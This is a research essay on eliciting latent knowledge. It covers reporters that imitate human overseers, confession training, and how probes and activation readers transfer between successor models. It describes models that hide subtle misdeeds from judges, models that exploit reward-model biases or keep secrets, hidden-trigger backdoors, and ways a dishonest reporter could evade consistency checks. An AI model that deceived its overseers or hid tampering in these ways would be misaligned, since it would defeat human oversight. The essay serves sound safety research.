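For R_1, this split is more realistic in one way than the jump from Alice to Bob, since a dangerous plan may involve a new kind of tampering, but it is less similar to R_1's situation in other ways. Hopkins and colleagues trained the models' stated verdicts and did not read their internal states, and they warn that their result may not extend to methods that do. Their labels were also unreliable. A GPT-5 judge with full information changed about a quarter of them, because it is hard to separate a lie from confusion or role-play. A reporter that answers questions about the diamond avoids that difficulty because nobody has to judge the model's intent.

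It is also unclear whether a model is well placed to report on itself. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves, and suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, on the theory that this persona can use the latent state more directly than an outside decoder can.

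Training a model to tell the truth about one subject also doesn't necessarily make it more honest about others. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports training models on true or false conclusions about whether a text's author was male or female, then testing them on unrelated subjects, including topics that the Chinese state censors. The training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the conclusions were true or false.

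### Doing without the overseer's labels

If the labels are causing the trouble, the developer could try to train R_1 without them. Unsupervised elicitation draws out what a model knows using only the model's own judgements, usually by looking for a set of answers that fit together. One such method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its inventors found that training on these labels worked about as well as training on the true ones.

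Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of this success simple methods could reproduce. In one, they took the model's first guesses, corrected any that contradicted each other, and trained on the result. If two answers to a maths problem give different numbers, they can't both be right, so the researchers kept the judgement the model was more confident in. This did almost as well as training on true labels on school maths problems and on judging which of two replies is better, but it fell short on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With over ten times as many examples, training on true labels gained about 10 percentage points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy.

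These conditions were favourable because the data were balanced and no idea was more prominent than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that the methods may fail where people's wrong beliefs are consistent and prominent, and report that the methods do much worse in more realistic settings. A human simulator produces a consistent set of beliefs of this kind. Tests on the quirky models showed a similar weakness. One unsupervised probe recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from everyone's questions mixed, which is how its designers meant it to be trained.

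Relying on easy cases with known answers is not a complete remedy either. According to a reply in the discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues' work, this doesn't work well in practice if the hard cases are different enough from the easy ones. This is another reason to use a chain with small steps, provided that each step is small for the reporter.

### Training models to confess

Confession training uses a different kind of label. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate account of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. A judge, usually another model, rewards the account for being accurate and complete, whatever happened in the task. Verifying one admitted fault is easier than searching a long piece of work for every possible fault, so an honest confession is relatively safe for the model.

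The method relies on the model being bad at predicting which lies the judge would miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the model's misdeeds are crude and half are subtle. The judge catches a concealed crude one 20% of the time and a concealed subtle one 0.2% of the time. The judge also mistakes 4% of true confessions for false ones, and the penalty is the same as for being caught. A model that can't tell crude from subtle would be caught about 10% of the time when it hid a misdeed, so it does better to confess everything. Once it can tell them apart, it does best by confessing the crude misdeeds and hiding the subtle ones. A model with that skill is a human simulator, since it says whatever the judge would accept.

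Developers can move the point at which this happens. They can give the judge more computing power than the model, or give the model a large reward for correctly confessing its most serious fault, so that it doesn't satisfy the judge with trivial ones. They can also set up tasks with a hidden opportunity to cheat, which they know about and the judge would otherwise miss. This uses the held-out overseer again, now for training, and teaches the model to admit faults that a judge could not have found alone. But the benefit may not extend beyond the tricks developers can think of, and a capable model may recognise which tasks are staged. Confession training is therefore a reasonable source of honest answers for a modestly capable M_1, but it becomes weaker further along the chain, as the models get better at predicting their judges.

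### Repeating the test at later steps

At each later link, the developer can repeat the test with overseers who know a little less and a little more than M_k. The better-informed overseer might be a specialist at first, and later a team with months to investigate. The developer can also reuse old cases. If R_6 correctly reported that a thief was playing old footage to the camera, and R_7 reports that nothing is wrong in the same case, R_7 has probably switched to simulation, even if it still fits every training label.

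The test cases lose their value if the developer keeps retraining R_7 until it passes. The test then becomes part of the training, and it favors a simulator of the better informed overseer as much as a translator. The Alignment Research Center found the same problem in contest entries that proposed training on a series of increasingly careful overseers and hoping that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might extrapolate to an overseer only somewhat more careful than the last one, who can still miss some tampering. Labeling each answer with the overseer who gave it doesn't solve this. The simplest reporter may then model how the labels were produced, and it could give any answer when asked how an overseer who never existed would respond.

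Eventually the chain reaches predictors that know things no available overseer can establish, like the trick in the table that only M_1 understands. Passing all the earlier tests shows that R_k does not simulate any of the overseers who set them, but it could still simulate a better one. Some indirect checks remain. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical events in which tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is suspicious, even if nobody knows what happened in the other. But they expect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent under such checks.

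### Many reporters and one alarm

Because no single test can establish that a reporter is honest, Christiano and colleagues advise anyone who had to act today to train many reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. The reporters should differ in their penalties, their network designs and the people who label their data. Some should be trained on data withheld from the predictor, so that it can't reliably predict how much the evaluators know. With step-by-step training, this could mean running several chains in parallel, each starting from a different first predictor.

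The rule is lopsided because the two kinds of mistake have different likely causes. A reporter that does well on the training cases and goes wrong later is probably doing something close to human simulation, and a simulator reports that all is well whenever a person would think so. A lone warning that no person would have given is therefore more credible than a reassuring majority. The Alignment Research Center rejected the opposite rule, which keeps the reporters that agree with the rest. If training favours certain simulators, they will agree with one another, and that rule will discard the honest reporter.

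More reporters mean more false alarms. If each of 20 reporters wrongly objects to 1% of harmless plans, independently of the others, together they reject about 18% of them, and 100 reporters would reject 63%. An owner with thousands of plans to choose from can tolerate losing 18%. The reasoning fails, however, if the developer rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing, because a single warning may then be no evidence that a plan is harmful.

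It is also hard to make the reporters differ in whether they translate or simulate. Some contest entrants proposed giving each one a random part of the latent state, hoping that some parts would contain enough to translate but too little to simulate. If simulation needs far fewer of the values than translation does, almost every part large enough for an honest reporter is also large enough for a simulator. If all the reporters are simulators, none will report a theft that fools people, however many there are.

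## Where honesty can be lost: a new way of predicting appears

The chain depends on the idea that a small change in the predictor requires only a small change in the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center described a case in which this fails. A predictor can have several fundamentally different ways of predicting, called modes of prediction. It can start using a new mode gradually, but an honest reporter needs a complete translator for that mode as soon as the predictor starts using it.

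### From cells to gliders

ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life world, where the overseers see only the number of live cells in each block. Suppose M_5, the fifth predictor in a chain, forecasts those numbers by working out what every cell will do. R_5 is a direct translator, which finds familiar objects by looking for their cell patterns.

M_6 still does this, but it has also learned to forecast the numbers in another way. It keeps a list of gliders with their positions and directions, moves each one along its diagonal, and counts five live cells for each, without working out which cells those are. It then averages the two forecasts:

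forecast = (1 − w) × forecast from cells + w × forecast from gliders

The weight w might be 1% in M_6 and 2% in M_7. The forecasts hardly change from one predictor to the next, so anyone who compared only the forecasts would conclude that the steps were small enough.

The reporter's task, however, changes abruptly. M_6's latent state contains a list of gliders, which R_5's dictionary of cell patterns cannot translate. To report everything M_6 has computed, R_6 needs a translator for the list as well as the one for the cells, and the new translator is just as complex when w is 1% as when it is 100%. There may also be no obvious intermediate form between a grid of cells and a list of gliders that would let the developer introduce the new translator in stages.

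A human simulator avoids the difficulty because it works from the predicted numbers, which M_6 outputs in the same format whichever mode produced them. If a simulator is simpler than a translator for the new mode, adding the simulator is the simplest way to answer questions about cases where M_6 uses that mode.

Gliders illustrate how abruptly a new way of predicting can appear, but not how much information honest reporting can then require. One of the overseers' own object types, type D, is a glider, so an honest reporter could answer questions about it by looking it up in the list, which would take far less information than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point about physics. They thought that if a predictor replaced one clean theory of matter with another, suitable penalties would pick out the honest translation relatively easily. The counterexample requires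 a new way of predicting that is hard to translate, such as one whose workings people would not recognise as concepts.

### Mixed reporters

ARC expected the result to be a mix of direct translator and human simulator, which might switch between the two depending on how the predictor represents a fact.

In the SmartVault, for example, an older mode might track solid objects around the room, while a newer one forecasts the video from patterns in the building's electrical signals and has no variable for any object. If a thief carries the diamond out behind a fake screen, the object mode represents the diamond leaving, and the mixed reporter correctly says that it is gone, although the camera still shows it. Now suppose that a long sequence of commands corrupts the camera's memory and drops the diamond down a shaft. Only the signal mode can predict this, and it represents the loss in a form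 that the reporter has never learned to read. The reporter therefore works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and answers that the diamond is safe.

Such a reporter could pass most tests a developer can set, because a held-out overseer who stages a theft will probably use methods that people understand, and the object mode may represent all of them. Its good record would be genuine, which makes it more dangerous than a pure simulator that fails the first test with old footage. Training probably added the signal mode because it improved forecasts in cases that the object mode handled badly. These cases are likely to include the complicated plans that no overseer can follow, so the reporter would first become dishonest in the cases where the owner most needs honest reports.

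Another idea from the contest, which won Sam Marks a prize, might seem to help. It penalises a reporter for changing its answers a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and keep halving the time. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two milliseconds and goes up between frames. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond.

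A mixed reporter might make the same kind of jump where one mode takes over from the other. But the simplest version of the penalty compares cases in which the predictor's latent states are close, and ARC objected that close states can describe very different worlds. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but can reverse what it says about the world. With two modes, similar worlds could also have very different latent states. If the object mode represents one theft and the signal mode represents a nearly identical one, the states may be so far apart that the penalty never compares them.

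### The price of a second translator

Adding a simulator can take fewer bits than adding a translator for the new mode. In the original example, a simulator took 1,000 bits and each honest update took 200. Now suppose a translator for the new mode takes 3,000 bits, also an invented figure, while the simulator still takes 1,000. To keep the two modes separate, assume for now that the old mode has stopped changing, so its translator carries over with no additional bits.

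Training adds a simulator or translator for the new mode only if it improves the reporter's answers enough to justify the extra complexity. Let G be the value, in bits, of answering that mode's labelled cases well once the predictor relies on the mode completely. If this value is proportional to the mode's weight, w, it equals wG. A simulator is worth adding when wG exceeds 1,000 bits, and a translator only when wG exceeds 3,000 bits. The table uses G = 10,000 bits.

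| Weight of the new mode | Value of good answers | Value minus cost of simulator | Value minus cost of translator | New mode's cases in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 bits | −800 bits | −2,800 bits | Old translator only |
| 8% | 800 bits | −200 bits | −2,200 bits | Old translator only |
| 12% | 1,200 bits | 200 bits | −1,800 bits | Simulator |
| 30% | 3,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 bits | Simulator |
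| 60% | 6,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Simulator |

The reporter has contained a simulator since the weight passed 10%, and the simulator already gives the labelled answer in every case. Adding a translator for the new mode would make the reporter 3,000 bits longer without improving anything that training measures. The translator would be worth that extra length above 30% only if the reporter had nothing else for the new mode. If the developer required the reporter to match every label exactly, the reporter would acquire the simulator even sooner, at the first link where the old translator got a labelled case wrong.

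In the original example, the developer could halve the honest update by halving the gap between predictors. Smaller steps don't help here, because the simulator's entry depends on the level w has reached, and the translator takes 3,000 bits at whichever link the reporter acquires it. Even if the developer saved so many checkpoints that w rose by only 0.01 percentage points between them, the simulator would still enter at 10%. The extra checkpoints would only show more precisely where it entered.

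This assumes that a partial translator is of little use, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose that 300 bits of translation could handle half of the new mode's cases. Training would add them once wG passed 600, before the simulator was worth adding. The simulator could then improve only the other half of the answers, so the partial translator would delay it until wG reached 2,000, at a weight of 20%, but would not keep it out. Training would not add the remaining 2,700 bits of translation until wG reached 5,400.

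Training separate reporters for different kinds of question is a better defence. If the 3,000 bits divide evenly among ten reporters, an honest reporter needs 300 bits for the new mode and a simulator still needs 1,000, so honesty takes fewer bits in all ten. But every reporter might need the same instructions for decoding the new mode. If these take s bits, each honest reporter needs s + (3,000 − s)/10 bits, which is below 1,000 only when s is less than about 780. Christiano and colleagues thought that with a big enough predictor, translation would become more complex than simulation even for a single narrow category of questions.

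Christiano and colleagues also described a kind of predictor that would make this problem worse, though they were not discussing chains of predictors. While working on a case, such a predictor trains a small special-purpose model, perhaps to simulate more quickly how certain objects interact. Each case could then involve its own new way of predicting, which an honest reporter would have to learn to interpret on the spot. They feared that the reporter would instead learn to train a helper model that answers as a person would. Small steps between predictors would not prevent this, because the new way of predicting does not exist until the predictor is running.

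### A translator inside the predictor

One reply to the counterexample is that a predictor might do better if its modes exchanged information than if it averaged their finished forecasts. In the Game of Life, it could track gliders through empty space, where this is quick, and convert them into cells where the details matter, such as in a collision. It would need a translator from gliders to cells, which an honest reporter could also use. The reporter would turn the list of gliders into cells and then apply R_5's dictionary, so the update might take a few dozen bits instead of thousands.

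The reply is convincing in this world. A glider has only 16 forms (four phases in each of four directions), so the conversion is short. With it, the predictor doesn't have to store the outcome of every possible collision.

ARC answered that its counterexamples concern predictors for which honest translation is more complex than either mode of prediction. An internal translator may then be complex too, and training will produce it only if it improves the forecasts more than adding the same number of bits to the new mode would. If each mode takes 2,000 bits and the internal translator would take 2,500, the predictor could instead use those 2,500 bits to more than double the complexity of its new mode. If that improves the forecasts more, the new mode keeps growing until it replaces the old one, and the predictor never needs a translator between them.

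ARC offered this as a further assumption that seemed easy to make, but didn't argue that it usually holds. It is least plausible when each mode contains information that the other lacks. If the object mode tracks the thief and the signal mode tracks the camera, neither can forecast whether the thief will appear on the video, and averaging their forecasts will not help much. A good predictor would have to pass some information between them, but it might pass only the few quantities that improve the forecast, such as whether something is blocking the lens, and leave out the diamond's position.

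### Whether the old translator survives

Once the reporter contains a simulator, the penalty on differences protects the old translator only weakly. Keeping the translator incurs no penalty as long as the old mode stays the same. But if the old mode is still changing, the honest update incurs a penalty of 200 bits at each link, while a rule that sends the old mode's questions to the simulator might incur 20. Both fit the labels equally well, so training would select the rule, and the reporter would stop being honest about anything.

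In that case the mixture might never appear. At the link where the simulator enters, keeping the old translator up to date brings the mixture's total to 1,200 bits, while a complete switch takes only 1,000. A mixed reporter is therefore most likely when the old mode has almost stopped changing, or when the search doesn't change parts that already work. Gradient descent may well behave this way if it starts from R_k, because it makes only small changes to weights that already produce correct answers.

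Smaller steps help preserve the old translator, even though they can't produce a new one. If the developer made the gaps more than ten times smaller, each honest update would take less than 20 bits and training would keep the translator. With the squared-weight penalty, these small updates would be penalized even less.

But a surviving translator is useful only while the predictor still represents some facts in the old mode. If the new mode gradually takes over, the reporter may keep its honest translator unchanged but use it for fewer and fewer facts. One precaution would be to keep running M_5 and R_5 after later models have been trained, and to reject any plan if either R_5 or the latest reporter reports a problem. This would take extra compute, but R_5 would still tell the owner about any tampering that M_5 could infer.

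### Mistakes in the labels

The chain can fail even without a new way of predicting if the overseers make mistakes. In the original example, an honest reporter stored each wrong label as an exception, which took 20 bits per label. Systematic mistakes do more damage than we would expect from that calculation.

Suppose overseers always misjudge a certain reflection in the glass around the diamond, and this makes ten labels wrong. Storing ten exceptions takes 200 bits. A rule for when people misjudge the reflection might take only 60, so training selects the rule, which is a small piece of a human simulator. Ten such rules would reduce the number of bits needed to complete the simulator from 1,000 to 400. Systematic mistakes therefore let a simulator form piece by piece, which a complexity penalty would otherwise prevent.

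Mistakes also bring a simulator into a new mode sooner. When w is 5%, good answers on the new mode's cases are worth 500 bits, half the bits a simulator requires. Twenty-five new mistakes would supply the other half. Mistakes are also more likely in these cases than elsewhere, because a new mode tends to involve plans that people find hard to judge.

The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they have to be. Christiano and colleagues considered collecting a billion labels without any mistakes, which means an error rate below about one in a billion. If 10,000 labels were enough, a rate well below one in 10,000 would do. A chain might need fewer labels at each link, since the reporter only has to learn an update. But Christiano and colleagues expected a reporter to need a lot of data when honest translation is complex compared with the predictor, and a new mode may create that situation.

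Researchers disagree about how important such mistakes are. According to Christiano and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written earlier about essentially the same failure, seemed tentatively optimistic about solving the problem for the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best model of the labels will always include the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes, and thought the more fundamental obstacle was that training tends to favor one reporter over another. They seem to be right, at least for the chain, because when a new mode is hard to translate, the penalty selects a simulator even if every label is correct.

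### A model of people inside the predictor

A simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people would need far fewer than 1,000 bits. If it needed only 150, switching to simulation would take fewer bits than an ordinary 200-bit honest update, even though the predictor still represented diamonds and thieves as before.

The saving could appear suddenly if a predictor that had forecast people only by extrapolating their movements began to model their beliefs. The number of bits needed to switch could then drop from 1,000 to 150 within a few links. Smaller steps would still protect the ordinary links, but at a link with a new mode of prediction to translate, the simulator would enter when w reached 1.5% instead of 10%.

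Christiano and colleagues doubted that a model of people would help the honest reporter too, even though it contains information about what people mean by "diamond". They considered a training method that gives a reporter credit if knowing the reporter makes the predictor shorter to describe. A direct translator earns some credit because it contains information about how people use words, which helps to describe the predictor's model of people. A human simulator earns the same credit because it contains at least as much of this information. The rest of the predictor would have to make up the difference in complexity, so they expected such methods to be "treading water".

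### Answers from an earlier model

A reporter can also fail by not changing enough. In the example with two modes, training adds nothing to the reporter until the new mode's weight reaches 10%. Before then, the reporter answers from the old mode and honestly reports what an earlier predictor would have worked out. If only the new mode represents a theft, the reporter says the diamond is safe.

ARC did not list this among the chain's problems. It is an inference from a passage in which Christiano and colleagues explained how a human simulator might get past consistency checks, including one that looks for suspicious correlations. In their example, a group of plans shares a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, so the diamond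 will look safe about half the time. But the overseer thinks tampering is no more likely than a real defence.

When a simulator sees a safe-looking diamond, it therefore treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. Over many plans, it reports each 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. Penalising this unexplained correlation would favour the direct translator, whose reports don't show it.

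To hide the pattern, a simulator must determine in which direction the overseer is wrong. It could do this by running the predictor many times, but that would be slow. Christiano and colleagues suggested that it could instead use an intermediate model, larger than the overseer's but far smaller than the predictor. If the overseer's model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If running time is proportional to size, the simulator could run the intermediate model 500 billion times in the time the predictor takes to run once.

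A chain of predictors may already contain an intermediate model that a reporter can use. If a later predictor still contains an earlier one's computation, as M_6 contains M_5's, the reporter can keep reading the earlier part with almost no update. This is most likely if the developer builds each model by adding neurons to the previous one. If the earlier computation has disappeared, the reporter would have to store the earlier predictor itself, which would normally be far more complex than a new translator.

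An outdated honest reporter is still better than a human simulator, because it can reveal any tampering that the earlier predictor understood. But it is hard to detect. To catch a reporter that answers from M_5, we need a case that M_5 would have got wrong but that someone can label correctly. There may be very few such cases late in the chain.

### What the counterexample proves

A possible failure was enough for ARC to reject the strategy, even if it would be uncommon. The counterexample proves that small changes in a predictor do not guarantee small changes in an honest reporter. A new way of predicting leads to dishonesty only if three other conditions hold: translating it is more complex than simulating a person, the predictor does not contain a translator that the reporter can reuse, and training finds the simpler simulator. ARC gave no probability for any of these.

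It is realistic for a predictor to have several modes. Christiano and colleagues expected real predictors to be messy, possibly with shortcuts for some situations and different kinds of model for others. They did not think this would make honest reporting easier, though it might delay the problem. In their deliberately simplified example, a method that fails on a unified model with a billion parameters might keep working on a messy predictor until it had a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to any one model.

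A messy predictor may nevertheless add many new modes over a long chain, and each one is another chance for a simulator to enter. If the honest update had an 80% chance of being easier for each new mode, independently of the others, a chain with five new modes would stay fully honest only about a third of the time. The developer would also have trouble knowing when to look, since the forecasts may improve smoothly throughout.

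ARC later worked on an approach that does not need the predictor to change smoothly. It looks for the "reason" why a model's outputs are correlated, and uses that reason to locate a concept inside the model. For the two Game of Life sensors that often fire 100 steps apart, the reason would be a moving pattern of five cells in one mode and an entry in the list of gliders in the other. In principle, a developer could therefore search each mode separately, without adapting an old translator to a new one. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues called this probably their most exciting approach to ELK, but admitted that they had no good answer to what counts as a reason.

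## Do neural networks change gradually enough for a reporter to keep up?

ARC's counterexample depends on a predictor whose workings change abruptly while its forecasts change smoothly, and only experiments can show how often real networks do that. The most relevant experiments come from researchers who read the activations of language models (the numbers that make up a latent state) and want to avoid rebuilding their tools for every new model. Language models are also predictors, though they predict text instead of camera footage. Most of these experiments test only one step, from a model to its direct successor. Many test only whether a feature stays readable, which is necessary for honest reporting but not sufficient.

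### Three ways to carry a reporter over

The simplest way to get a reporter for M_(k+1) is to reuse R_k unchanged. This requires no labels or training, but it works only if the new predictor represents each concept in roughly the same place as the old one did.

If it doesn't, the developer can fine-tune R_k by continuing to train it on labelled cases from the new predictor. The fine-tuned reporter can follow a concept that has moved, but every mistake in the labels pushes training towards a human simulator.

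A developer can also leave R_k alone and learn a map from the new predictor's activations to the old one's. If h_k and h_(k+1) are the activations of the two predictors on the same input, training chooses the map P that minimises

average of ‖P h_(k+1) − h_k‖²

over many inputs, and the new reporter applies R_k to P h_(k+1). For two networks with 4,096 activations in a layer, a linear map contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a linear probe contains 4,097. But one map serves every question, and fitting it takes no labels, so the overseers' mistakes cannot influence it. Its weakness is that training rewards it only for reproducing what M_k computed. If M_(k+1) has learned a new mode of prediction, the map has no reason to preserve what that mode represents, and the reporter goes on answering from the earlier model.

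*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests such maps by moving probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia language model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same features in the larger model restored their accuracy. The move therefore probably preserved the features, and only the probes' weights on them were wrong.

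### Probes on a model's successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) has the best measurements of how well probes work when reused unchanged on a successor model. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. The training prompts included harmless and harmful requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person.

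In the successors, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes hardly got worse. Their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts of the type used in training, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two classes, compared with the 82% to 86% they would have kept if rotation alone determined the loss.

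Losses this small could still add up over a long chain. For example, if every link turned the direction by 30°, each time towards a new part of the latent state, the separation that a fixed probe measures would be multiplied by cos 30°, about 0.87, at each link. That would leave 49% of the original separation after five links and 24% after ten. Refitting the probe at every link would stop the losses from building up. Some links may need no refitting. Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, and found that their activations had turned by little more than one degree at most.

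The feature that stayed stable in these results was partly the appearance of harm rather than actual harm, since the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. A probe that detects appearances transfers as smoothly as one that detects facts. In the same way, a chain of reporters preserves a human simulator once one appears.

Where in the text a reporter reads also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with the versions that come out of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It uses probes that read information about a text's authorship, scored by d′, the distance between the average scores of two classes in standard deviations. While the model was reading the text, moving a probe from one version to the other lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth of the network. At the last position,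 where the model forms its answer, transfer was only partial. In the upper third of the network, the moved probes' average d′ ranged from close to zero to 2.0.

A reporter therefore has a better chance of keeping up if it reads the state in which a predictor takes in evidence rather than the state in which it prepares an answer. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models support this, since probes on late layers were less predictable than probes on earlier ones.

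Tsatsos cites 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The directions that revealed the trigger carried over between models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not from one base model to another. This favours building a chain from checkpoints of one network rather than from separately trained models.

### Readers that answer in words

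The reporter in ELK has to answer many questions, not just one fixed question like a probe. The nearest working equivalent is a language model that takes another model's activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples. They put placeholder symbols in the reader's prompt, added the activations to the reader's internal state at those positions, and asked a question in ordinary language, such as whether a statement was true.

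The researchers trained each oracle only on the original model's activations, then used it on fine-tuned versions without further training. On Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, the oracle identified a hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These results do concern reporting, because the models would not reveal their secrets and the researchers knew the right answers. They also show that an oracle can be far from reliable after one link.

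A natural language autoencoder is trained without labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model turns an activation into a short description and a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

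Both halves of the autoencoder begin as copies of the model it reads, so the reader has that model's concepts from the start. In one test, the autoencoder read a model that had been trained to exploit the biases of the system scoring that model's answers. The model had learned about those biases from invented documents describing a University of Oxford study. The autoencoder's training text contained none of these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. A developer could likewise start the reader for each new predictor as a copy of that predictor. However, the copy would also contain the predictor's model of people, and Christiano and colleagues warned against this kind of reuse.

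No overseer scores the descriptions for agreement with what people believe, so training does not favour a human simulator, but it does not favour the truth either. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the measure compares vectors, not claims, so a good score does not show that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were usually right about the theme but often wrong about details. For a text about a dynasty, for instance, a description might mention a king who does not appear in the text.

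Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well these readers work on models they were not made for. They applied autoencoders made for four models to 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, all trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The table shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts about the game, in units of the typical spread between ordinary prompts in the original model. It also shows how much the fraction of variance explained changed.

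| Original model | Movement on Taboo prompts | Change in score, Taboo prompts | Change in score, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The old reader worked about as well as before on three of the four models. On the largest, it did much worse, especially on prompts about the behaviour that fine-tuning had changed. A developer who checked a carried-over reader only on ordinary inputs would miss most of the damage. After a much bigger step, the autoencoder for the original model was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same family as the first model in the table but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), mostly code.

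The same group also had the autoencoders describe the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. For most of the secret words, the descriptions revealed the word at one or more positions in the prompt, even before the user's question began. A developer could use this method to look for what changed between each checkpoint and the next. The method rescales every difference to the same length, so in principle a new mode with a weight of 1% might show up as clearly as one with a weight of 50%. However, the group did not try it on a new way of predicting, and a small difference may be mostly noise.

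Tests with known answers are still the only way to tell whether such descriptions are true, and these tests become less useful as models become more capable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period in which a book was written. The model usually did better when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text itself, so the descriptions contained knowledge that it could not report directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, could answer much more accurately from the text alone, which left little for descriptions of its activations to add. The developer would therefore have to keep finding new facts that each more capable predictor represents but does not report.

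As the reader was trained for longer, its scores for the historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose and then fell, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a judge reward true statements and penalise false ones for a short time at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

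### Retraining can teach a reader to leave things out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that when a reader loses accuracy on a changed model, training it on that model's activations can reduce its accuracy further. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, then compared three kinds of oracle on each copy.

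In the clearest case, an oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time. An oracle trained on a copy with the same secret word should have done best, but it named the word only 35% of the time. It could often still name other copies' words. The gap was much smaller for copies that refused to discuss their secret, and every oracle did worse on those copies.

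Probes could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations, but the later layers suppressed it before the oracle answered. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge had in effect reappeared inside the oracle. A likely cause is that the word was present throughout the training activations while the training questions were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

This is the most direct evidence in this area about reporting itself, and it counts against a chain that relies on retraining. Retraining might teach a reporter to skip facts that the new predictor always represents and that no overseer knows to ask about. However, the experiment trained new oracles instead of adapting an old one with a penalty on changes, so a reporter adapted that way might do better.

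There is some evidence that training with the right questions helps. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued to train an existing autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on differences between models and rewarded it for naming the secret words of six Taboo models. On seven other Taboo models, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the same training raised the share only from 5.9% to 10%.

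### Sudden changes and coexisting algorithms

All these comparisons start from models that already had the feature being compared. The reporter's task is harder when a predictor learns a new way to do something, and researchers knew before 2025 that this can happen quickly.

In one well-known case, a language model learns to continue repeated patterns, so that if "A B" appeared earlier in a text, it predicts "B" when "A" appears again. According to teaching material from Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, the parts of the model responsible for this change suddenly from random behaviour to systematic copying.

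A second case is grokking, in which a network answers every training example correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, it suddenly gets the new ones right as well. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained this in a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built a second circuit that could add any two numbers. Accuracy on new examples jumped only when this general circuit was nearly complete and the network was removing the memorised answers.

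For much of that time, both circuits contributed to the same answer, but the newer one had little influence. This is the closest real analogue of ARC's predictor with a new mode at low weight. Someone who watched only the network's accuracy would not have noticed the general circuit until long after it began to form. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that still use two general methods side by side at the end of training. One method adds the two numbers as angles on a circle. The other finds the midpoint between two points on the circle and works out the answer from its position.

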